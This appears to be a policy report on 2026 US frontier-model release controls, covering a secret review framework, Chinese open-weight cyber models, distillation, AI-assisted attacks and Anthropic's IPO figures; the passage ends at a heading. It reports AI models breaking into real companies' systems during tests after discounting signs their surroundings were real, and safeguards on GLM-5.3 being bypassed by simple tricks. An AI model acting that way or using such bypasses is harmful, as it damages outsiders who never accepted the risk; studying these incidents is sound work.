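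The table probably exaggerates the current burden on small companies. The framework is voluntary and covers only state-of-the-art models, which a developer with $100 million in revenue is unlikely to have. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out of it. Nolan reported that some people thought companies trying to catch up with the leaders could benefit from facing fewer regulatory obstacles. Fixed costs will matter more if the threshold stays the same while small developers' models improve.

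Contacts in Washington have already become a bigger advantage. A person familiar with the process told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Those companies could ask what "state-of-the-art" meant and plan their next launch around the answer. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. That would also weaken the security benefit, since the developers missing from review would be the ones officials knew least about.

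*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the groups behind the September letter argued that secrecy strengthened the biggest labs while everyone else worked without knowing what the framework contained. Publishing it would give all developers the same information, but the same $3 million would still be a heavier burden on the smaller company. The government could reduce that burden by paying for the secure computers itself or by lending small developers staff with security clearances.

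### Makers of open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models and includes an assurance that nothing in it restricts them after release. That assurance is worth little, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. The exemption before release matters more, but officials may not keep it. They told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

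For now, the makers of open-weight models avoid the review, its cost and the limits on their own staff. But some of them told Nolan that the exemption could hurt them, because cautious customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". A hospital, for example, might pick a model that federal testers had examined over one they had not, even if the testers had never published a result. These makers also did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

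This fear assumes that developers can use a review in their marketing. The White House denies approving anything, so an official seal is unlikely. But a salesperson can still tell a customer that the government has tested the model, which an open-weight developer outside the framework cannot do.

Developers also differ greatly in influence. Nvidia, one of the largest American producers of open-weight models, sent staff to the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Lutnick and Trump the week before. A small company or university lab that publishes model weights had no comparable chance to argue for its interests.

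The exemption for open-weight models is odd on security grounds, because a mistaken release is hardest to correct when the weights are public. It makes some sense while the most capable American models are closed and foreign developers would not volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). But if an American company published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Astra, the government would have no agreed way to test it first.

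### Customers left off the list

A restricted launch imposes costs on businesses that officials and developers never considered. Suppose a software company employs 1,000 programmers at $250,000 each a year, and a new model would make them 5% more productive than the best model on general sale. Each month without the new model costs the company about $1 million. It can absorb one such month, but if a direct competitor gets early access and keeps its advantage for half a year, the company may also lose customers.

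The harm to security may be more serious. In the earlier illustration of 600 software flaws, a 30-day head start removed three-quarters of the exposure, but only for owners who had the model during those 30 days. A company that isn't on the list gets the model on the same day as the attackers. Officials can reasonably put a power grid ahead of a payroll company, and a shorter list lowers the risk of a leak. The company can still object that, with no published criteria, it can't tell whether it was considered and rejected, or how to qualify next time.

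Nobody has said publicly whether foreign customers can qualify as trusted partners, the organizations that get a model before the public does. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the British government did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

This was a change from April, when OpenAI arranged its own briefings to vet the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and sign them up for its cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). If the framework now requires American consent, the company can no longer promise an allied government a date for access.

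Allies still had some access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. But in October, Conner still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as an open question. An ally that relies on these models to protect its hospitals and banks needs access that does not depend on favor.

Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis company, thought the American restrictions risked helping Chinese developers win foreign sales. Allied governments also have less say than before. RUSI, the British defense think tank, warned that decisions about who may use frontier models were quietly being removed from open political debate.

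### What rules would change

The dispute is over how much officials should have to decide in advance and explain afterwards. Almost nobody involved wants the government to ignore dangerous models. An article in Tech Policy Press that criticized the secrecy conceded that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress accepted that officials might need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate.

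A published threshold would let a developer estimate during training whether its model would need a review. For example, the rule might cover any model that can take control of half of a set of simulated company networks without human help. A startup could build similar exercises and test its own model. But any fixed number will go out of date, and a developer might train its model to score just below it.

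The June order limits government access to 30 days but sets no consequence if officials have not finished by then. If the developer could release the model by default after the deadline, a slow agency could no longer hold up a launch, but a dangerous model might be released before officials had finished. A compromise would allow one extension of, say, 15 days if a senior official described a specific danger in writing, so the developer would know that it would wait at most 45 days.

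Written reasons would have helped in June, when talks about Fable 5 stalled over a reported demand for unbreakable safeguards. If officials had had to state the highest attack success rate they would accept, both sides would have seen sooner whether the standard was achievable. Officials could put the details of an attack in a classified annex for the developer's cleared staff.

An appeal is useful only if it is quick, because a six-month court case would outlast the lead of a typical model. The existing system offers even less, because when a developer formally agrees to wait, there is no order for a court to overturn. Just Security published an argument that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to guarantee access to the courts whatever legal power officials used, and possibly to let Congress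 itself override a restriction. A small panel of judges or experts with security clearances could rule within days.

Equal treatment of rivals matters most to valuations, because a delay costs a developer far more when a competitor can launch freely. Two models with the same test results should face the same conditions. If one is already on general sale, delaying the other gives defenders little extra time and mostly moves customers from one company to the other. Officials might still have good reasons to treat two companies differently, such as weaker protection against theft at one of them, but they would have to state those reasons.

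Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, made the most detailed proposals for changing the framework. She objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with technical expertise outside the agency can catch a mistake. She wanted the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while federal agencies kept the final decision. She also proposed that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does.

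These centers already have secure buildings and trained staff, and they do not rely on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the government, and several have worked for the agencies whose judgment they would be checking, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure. Liu acknowledged that another assessor would add time and expense, but considered both manageable. How manageable they are for a developer depends on whether the assessor works within the 30 days or after them. Her criteria for trusted partners would add much less of either and would directly help the companies left off the list.

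### The case for secrecy and flexibility

People who defended the unpublished framework to the Daily Signal cited national security and said the document was still changing. The national security defense is strong for the tests themselves, just as schools have good reason to keep exam papers secret while publishing the syllabus and pass mark. Developers could game published tests, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack American testers can detect.

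In August, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Publishing the deadline, the criteria for trusted partners or the name of the office in charge would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test.

Flexibility is a stronger argument for leaving the framework unpublished. Trump's June order focused on what hackers could do with a model. Within weeks, OpenAI's models had broken into another company with no hacker directing them, a case that a threshold based only on misuse might not have covered. Officials working from an unpublished draft could respond by limiting employees' access to models under review, while a formal rule might have taken months to amend. Some industry participants at the August meeting found the guidance thin, but others attributed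 this to the framework's need to change with the technology.

Published rules can allow for this if they include a short-lived emergency power. Officials would have to use that power openly and explain their decisions later, which takes more preparation than improvising. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, thought the government lacked this preparation. He told Politico that it had hired none of the experts it needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve, PYMNTS reported.

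Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would give a civilian agency the lead in overseeing frontier models. The White House could answer most of Conner's questions without waiting for Congress. The June order classifies only the tests and the threshold, so officials could publish the rest of the framework at any time.

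## Summer and autumn 2026: rival Chinese models and AI-assisted attacks

On June 16, 2026, four days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model. Security firms soon reported that it matched leading American models at some cyber tasks. This gave opponents of release controls a new argument, that Washington was holding back American products while Chinese developers took the customers. In the autumn, authorities in Britain, Japan and the United States reported waves of attacks that they linked to AI, which gave supporters of controls an argument too. Both arguments are weaker than they look, because price alone gave customers a strong reason to choose Chinese models, and many attackers used models that delaying new American releases would not have kept from them.

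### What the June tests measured

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described evaluations of GLM-5.2 by two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. Semgrep's evaluation, *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), tested whether models could find one common kind of flaw in real open-source applications. A website with this flaw shows a user's private record to any visitor who changes the ID number in the web address. Automated tools often miss it because the only sign of it in the code is a missing check.

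Semgrep scored each model with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P, or precision, is the share of the model's alarms that point to real flaws. R, or recall, is the share of real flaws that the model finds. Suppose an application has 20 flaws and a model raises 16 alarms, 7 of them correct. Its precision is 44%, its recall is 35% and its F1 score is 39%.

GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 but only 28% with newer Opus models, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%. Semgrep's own system, which lists the parts of an application that visitors can reach and directs the model to them, scored 61% with GPT-5.5. Better tools thus tripled GPT-5.5's score, a much bigger difference than that between GLM-5.2 and Claude. Semgrep cautioned that it had run one task once, on one dataset, so GLM-5.2's two-point lead over Opus 4.6 might vanish in a second run.

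In Graphistry's test of 59 security tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 28, tying with some setups of closed models, while Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own tools, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. eWeek noted that the results did not prove GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at building exploits or carrying out a whole attack.

Government testers found that it could not. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published on July 8, put the model's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, from February. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported a similar weakness, finding that the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

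| Test | GLM-5.2 | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding missing access checks (F1) | 39% | 20% to 37% with standard tools; 53% to 61% with Semgrep's | Semgrep |
| Graphistry's security tasks | 28 of 59 | 35 of 59 (Claude Opus with Graphistry's tools) | eWeek |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% (Opus 4.8), 65.6% (Mythos Preview), 70.5% (GPT-5.5) | CAISI |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% (Opus 4.8), 40.7% (GPT-5.5), 57.2% (Mythos Preview) | CAISI |
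| Average steps in the simulated company attack | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 (the strongest models) | UK AISI and CAISI |

GLM-5.2 had therefore caught up at finding at least one kind of flaw, but not at exploiting flaws. For a criminal, the practical gap was smaller than the difference in these scores. CAISI tested the American models' skills with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks, even with its own safeguards in place.

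### How far behind the Chinese models were

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap in months. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ran longer simulated attacks, and matched each open-weight model to the earlier closed model with the most similar results. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the long attacks. In 2025 the gap for open-weight models had been six to ten months.

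The Chinese developer Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, because it considered the model so good at exploiting flaws.

GLM-5.3 was still easy to misuse after the extra two weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The study also found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and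 has an interest in portraying it as careless, but American government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Estimates of the remaining gap vary by skill and tester. Mythos Preview appeared on April 7, so the exploit results imply a gap of less than five months. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. That would put it roughly where the leading models were in February, before Mythos Preview existed. Z.ai may have trained the model especially well for building exploits, which could explain the difference. On general ability, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cited a Mozilla report that put the gap at four months.

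These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos said China might well have private models much better than its public ones. Others thought a shortage of advanced chips would keep Chinese developers behind. American companies also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

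### Price or access

By the end of June, GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to more than 400 models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). This is a sign of real demand, but OpenRouter's customers don't represent the whole market. They can change models easily, while many large companies buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider and take longer to switch.

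Despite the timing, the June shutdown of Fable 5 probably does not by itself explain why a customer would choose China's GLM-5.2. The American models closest to it in ability, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, stayed on sale throughout. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, so customers who wanted the best replacement for Fable 5 had better choices from American companies.

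The Chinese models' obvious advantage is price. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The discount continued with the next generation. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. At those prices, a company running a million such tasks a month would save $1.66 million monthly by accepting the slightly weaker model.

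Chinese developers also charged low prices before the shutdown. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS dated June 12, the day of Lutnick's letter, counted at least seven capable Chinese developers whose prices were designed to undercut American rivals.

Some customers, especially foreign ones, may have switched to models they could run on their own computers because they feared another shutdown, which American officials cannot impose on such models. Those losses would count as caused by government control, even though an equally good American model was available when the customers switched.

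Usage data from before, during and after the shutdown could help to separate these motives. If Chinese models had been gaining two percentage points of a market each month and gained three in June, only the extra point could plausibly be due to the shutdown. If the gain then fell below two points in July, some customers had probably gone back to Fable 5. If it stayed at three, worry about future orders might be part of the reason, but so might a better Chinese model. OpenRouter's ranking alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The market share that satellite makers lost after a new rule was likewise not necessarily lost because of the rule.

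Later evidence also suggests that price drove interest in open-weight models more than access did. That interest kept growing even though both June restrictions had ended by July 9. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do much of the coding work that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. In August, Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The two figures are months apart, however, and Fireworks' total is not limited to Chinese models.

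Cheap rivals probably threaten American developers' valuations more than a two-week delay does. If a model that is almost as good costs a third as much, developers have to cut their prices whether or not the government interferes. Cheap rivals also make a delay more damaging, because customers waiting for a new American model have an acceptable alternative. Price competition and release controls therefore make each other worse, and investors may struggle to tell which caused a fall in margins.

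American models still led on quality in August. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* repeated the test for missing access checks and found GLM-5.3 about equal to Opus 4.8 at a seventh of the cost. Claude Opus 5 did better than both, and so did GPT-5.6 Luna, which was part of June's staged release.

### Copying through the front door

Chinese developers may have closed part of the gap by distillation. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions and trains its own model to predict them, one token at a time. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training adjusts the new model's weights to reduce this quantity:

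L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here p is the probability that the new model gives to the token the stronger model wrote. L is zero if the new model predicts every token with certainty, and rises as the predictions get worse. The developer needs only the text of the answers, so it can do this with an ordinary customer account.

Distillation can cost far less than research. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, for example, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000. A serious effort might cost many times more, but Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in half a year on computing for research and future models.

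On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reported that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing products. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

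Researchers at Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about it. Similar answers can raise suspicion, but outsiders cannot see a company's training data.

Some results suggest that copying does not fully explain how well Chinese models perform. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* tested models on ten simulated break-ins whose flaws were not public, so no model could have memorized them. Chinese models that had allegedly copied Claude Opus 4.6, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, regularly beat it, which a pure copy would rarely do. Claude may have refused some of the tasks, but the post also reported a lead in ordinary work, which refusals would not explain.

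GLM-5.3 is also hard to reconcile with the official's view. It came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, although Anthropic had never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Z.ai could have learned from other American models, but it can hardly have collected millions of answers from Mythos Preview unless someone leaked access on a large scale.

If distillation does matter, it supports both sides of the argument over release controls. Selling a model to everyone gives rivals a chance to copy it, which shortens the developer's lead. Restricting it to approved customers makes copying harder but gives up most of the sales. Suppose a model released to everyone earns $1 billion a month in extra profit for six months before rivals catch up, for a total of $6 billion. If the same model were restricted to approved customers, it would earn $300 million a month but keep its lead for eight months,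 for a total of $2.4 billion. The restricted model's lead would have to last 20 months to earn as much as the general release.

A developer would do better to stop suspected copiers without turning away other customers, for example by checking identities, limiting bulk use and closing networks of fake accounts. A determined rival can still get around these measures by buying access through middlemen. Because a copied model can also help foreign armies and criminals, the government has a broader interest than the developer and might accept a loss of sales that the developer would not.

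### The autumn attacks

Security researchers had warned in June that criminals were interested in GLM-5.2. According to Axios, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its limits. One trick was to claim they wanted to protect their own company. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security thought much of the AI-written malware in circulation was still poor, because few criminals had the skill to use the models well.

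By November, attackers seemed to be doing better. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks used existing methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

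Reported breaches rose much more sharply in Japan. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven reports to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not count them separately. A single break-in at a supplier with many clients might also have produced many reports.

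On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). Governments as well as criminals may be involved. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber services to the US government, mentioned reports that suspected Chinese state attackers had used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August.

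None of these warnings proves that a particular model caused the rise. Blanco reported that, as of October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly traced to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But the absence of traced attacks is only weak evidence of safety, because nobody except the criminal has a record of the conversation when a model runs on a private computer, whereas OpenAI has a record when a criminal uses ChatGPT.

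In an experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used Mozilla's published security fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla publishes these fixes before it ships them to users, and the model worked out what each one repaired. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening a malicious web page.

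Anthropic's researchers had warned of this danger when they tested Mythos Preview, and it complicates the case for giving defenders a head start. Programs such as Project Glasswing produce many more fixes, and attackers can use a downloadable model to turn published fixes into attacks on users who have not yet installed them. Keeping Mythos from the public does not protect those users.

### Which attacks could release controls have stopped?

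The answer depends on how the attacker gets the model. The table covers the kind of control the government used in 2026, which delays new closed American models.

| How AI enters the attack | Effect of delaying new American models | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker downloads a Chinese open-weight model | None | Faster repairs, or limits on publication in China |
| The attacker buys resold access to a model already on general sale | None | Identity checks and account bans |
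| The attacker needs a new American model that has no equal | Blocks the attack until release, or until an equal model appears | Strong safeguards at release |
| A model breaks out of a developer's own test | None | Cutting the test off from the internet |

Most of what the NCSC described belongs in the first two rows. Delaying GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 by a few more weeks would not have removed GLM-5.2 from anyone's computer, and resellers could have kept selling access to older American models. Since ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, funding security staff at hospitals and small companies would probably have prevented more attacks than a stricter release rule.

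The third row is where release controls can help. The autumn might have been worse if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, without the safeguards it later built for Fable 5. Attackers would have had a strong exploit builder almost five months before GLM-5.3. Nobody can count any attacks the restriction prevented, but the rise in attacks does not show that it failed.

US developers can partly control the resale of access to their closed models, because they can identify suspicious accounts and close them. A rule requiring developers to know their large customers would apply for as long as a model was on sale, whereas a review window ends on launch day, and thieves can begin reselling access soon afterwards.

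### Models that broke out during tests

Some of the year's most alarming incidents involved no criminal. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, AI found previously unknown flaws and carried out the entire attack without human direction, according to Booz Allen.

Anthropic then disclosed four cases between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but setup errors had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions.

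Other developers had similar accidents. Meta confirmed one, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Google's model had entered three companies' systems.

A control on public release would not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during tests, not customer use. It could make such accidents more likely, because a developer that has to prove before launch that a model is not too dangerous will run more hacking tests, and each one is another chance to make a mistake with the network. The secure environment in the August framework would reduce this risk during the government's review, but developers do much of their testing before the review begins.

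The incidents are still an argument for government involvement, since the victims were outsiders who had not agreed to any risk. They support rules for how companies test models, such as requiring physical separation from the internet, an independent check of the setup and prompt notice to anyone affected. Such rules would cost a developer far less revenue than a delayed launch, and they would also apply to models it never sells.

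### How long an American control can work

A release control that binds only American developers can still reduce risk if the model it delays can do something dangerous that no available substitute can. Let W be the number of days officials hold the model back, and S the number of days until someone releases a comparable model without effective safeguards. The control then restricts attackers for:

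min(W, S) days

For Mythos Preview, S was roughly 143 days, the time between its announcement on April 7 and the end of August, when Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. With that lead, a 30-day review would have given 30 days of protection. A one-year hold would have given 143 days, and the developer would have lost sales for the other 222 with little benefit to security. If a model is no better at hacking than one already available for download, S is zero and even a short delay achieves nothing.

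This calculation assumes that defenders use the time, which requires them to have the model. It also treats all attackers alike. Delaying a public release has little effect on a foreign intelligence service that has a strong private model. Criminals with modest skills depend much more on what they can buy or download, so a control mainly restrains these criminals.

Leaks shorten the protection. If an attacker gains control of an approved customer's account after 15 days, S is 15 for that attacker but may still be 143 for everyone else. Distillation could also shorten it, but more slowly, and it needs many more of the model's answers. Officials also have to apply the controls to every American developer with a comparable model, including makers of open-weight models, which the August framework left out.

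A control may become harmful if it leaves defenders with weaker tools than attackers. One security researcher told Axios that he used the newest American models to anticipate what attackers would soon be able to do, and he worried that restrictions would stop him from doing so as Chinese models improved. By the autumn, anyone could download GLM-5.3, so it would have been hard to justify keeping a better American model from a hospital's security team for long.

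In June, according to Axios, David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, which is longer than most later measurements. If the gap keeps shrinking, officials will have to shorten reviews or accept that they protect less. China could make American reviews useful for longer by restricting its own developers. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon change its rules because of the security risks. Z.ai's two-week pause in August was a small step in that direction, but the company still published the weights. Without Chinese restrictions, delaying the release of an American model that is as large an advance as Mythos Preview can protect defenders for about four to seven months at most.

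## October to December 2026: Anthropic lists and OpenAI waits

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, five months after the government made it withdraw its two newest models. The company raised more money than any other had in an IPO. OpenAI, which was required only to stagger a release, was by then planning to wait until 2027 to list. Anthropic's success suggests that government control did not badly damage valuations, since Anthropic was the company it hit hardest. But a share price also reflects growth, costs, rivals and the mood of the market, so the listing does not show that control had little effect on its valuation.

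### What Anthropic told investors about Washington

Anthropic warned in its October 26 prospectus that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company thought this might mean investigations, selectively applied rules, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic also listed the possible return of the Commerce Department's export controls, the White House's review framework and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. It did not name President Trump, who had attacked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on social media in September.

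Warnings like these are weak evidence of harm. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies routinely warn about policy changes, especially if they sell to the government. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reported that Anthropic even told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning about export controls deserves more weight than most because the government had already imposed them once.

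*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. Opponents of regulation often make the same argument. The warning is consistent with Anthropic's support for regulation, because a rule can be good for the public and still cost shareholders money, and a prospectus has to cover that cost.

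Investors also learned from the filing that Anthropic might hold back a model without any government order. Before each release, a team of specialists studies whether the model could help attackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

Outside shareholders would have little power to overrule such a decision. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Buyers of the shares therefore accepted some risk of delay from the company as well as from the government.

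### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Another political risk in the prospectus came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was unrelated to releases. Early in 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the department exclude a supplier's products from military systems, including those its contractors build. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

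Anthropic fought the designation in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

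The Pentagon's departure did little visible damage to sales. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, while the department was moving its work elsewhere. The greater danger is that companies that sell to the Pentagon will avoid Claude even for civilian work, to protect their contracts. If such companies account for 3% of Anthropic's sales and half of them leave, Anthropic would lose about $1 billion a year at the third quarter's rate of revenue, several times the likely direct loss from the June shutdown.

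The designation also makes it harder to measure what release controls cost. An investor who paid less for Anthropic because of its disputes with the government might have been worried about the Pentagon, another export order or both, and the share price doesn't show which. The court's reasoning could matter to other developers, because every company that runs a closed model can change how the model behaves.

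### Revenue before and after the June shutdown

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives exact figures for the second and third quarters and for the first half of the year. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus those for the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
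|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | n/a | Loss of $1.67 billion |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | $6.82 billion (144%) | Profit of $974 million |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion (47%) | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's growth slowed after the June shutdown. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, First Read* that the third quarter was the first to add fewer dollars of revenue than the quarter before. The timing does not fit a direct loss of sales, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for the last 18 days of the second quarter, when revenue grew fastest, and Fable 5 was back on the first day of the third. But the slowdown could still partly reflect customers who took their work elsewhere after the shutdown.

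A rough calculation puts a likely upper limit on that effect. If revenue had grown by as many dollars in the third quarter as in the second, it would have been about $1.4 billion higher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and contract discounts reduced growth by about $600 million, and suggested that cheaper rivals may have forced some of them. That leaves roughly $800 million, or 5% of the quarter's revenue, to be explained by everything else: the Claude models that users disliked, OpenAI's strong new model, a possible summer lull and any customers who left because of the June order. Those departures probably explain only a small part. The calculation is illustrative because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown in a quieter year.

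Other figures in the prospectus are too coarse to reveal a modest loss of trust. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If the June order had made each of them spend 2% less, the figure would still have been about 882%.

Anthropic's net loss, about $104 billion over nine months, is also a poor measure of harm. Most of it came from accounting charges on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

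The third-quarter operating loss excludes those charges. It arose because Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost far more than its long-term ones, and recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### Why fixed commitments make a delay more expensive

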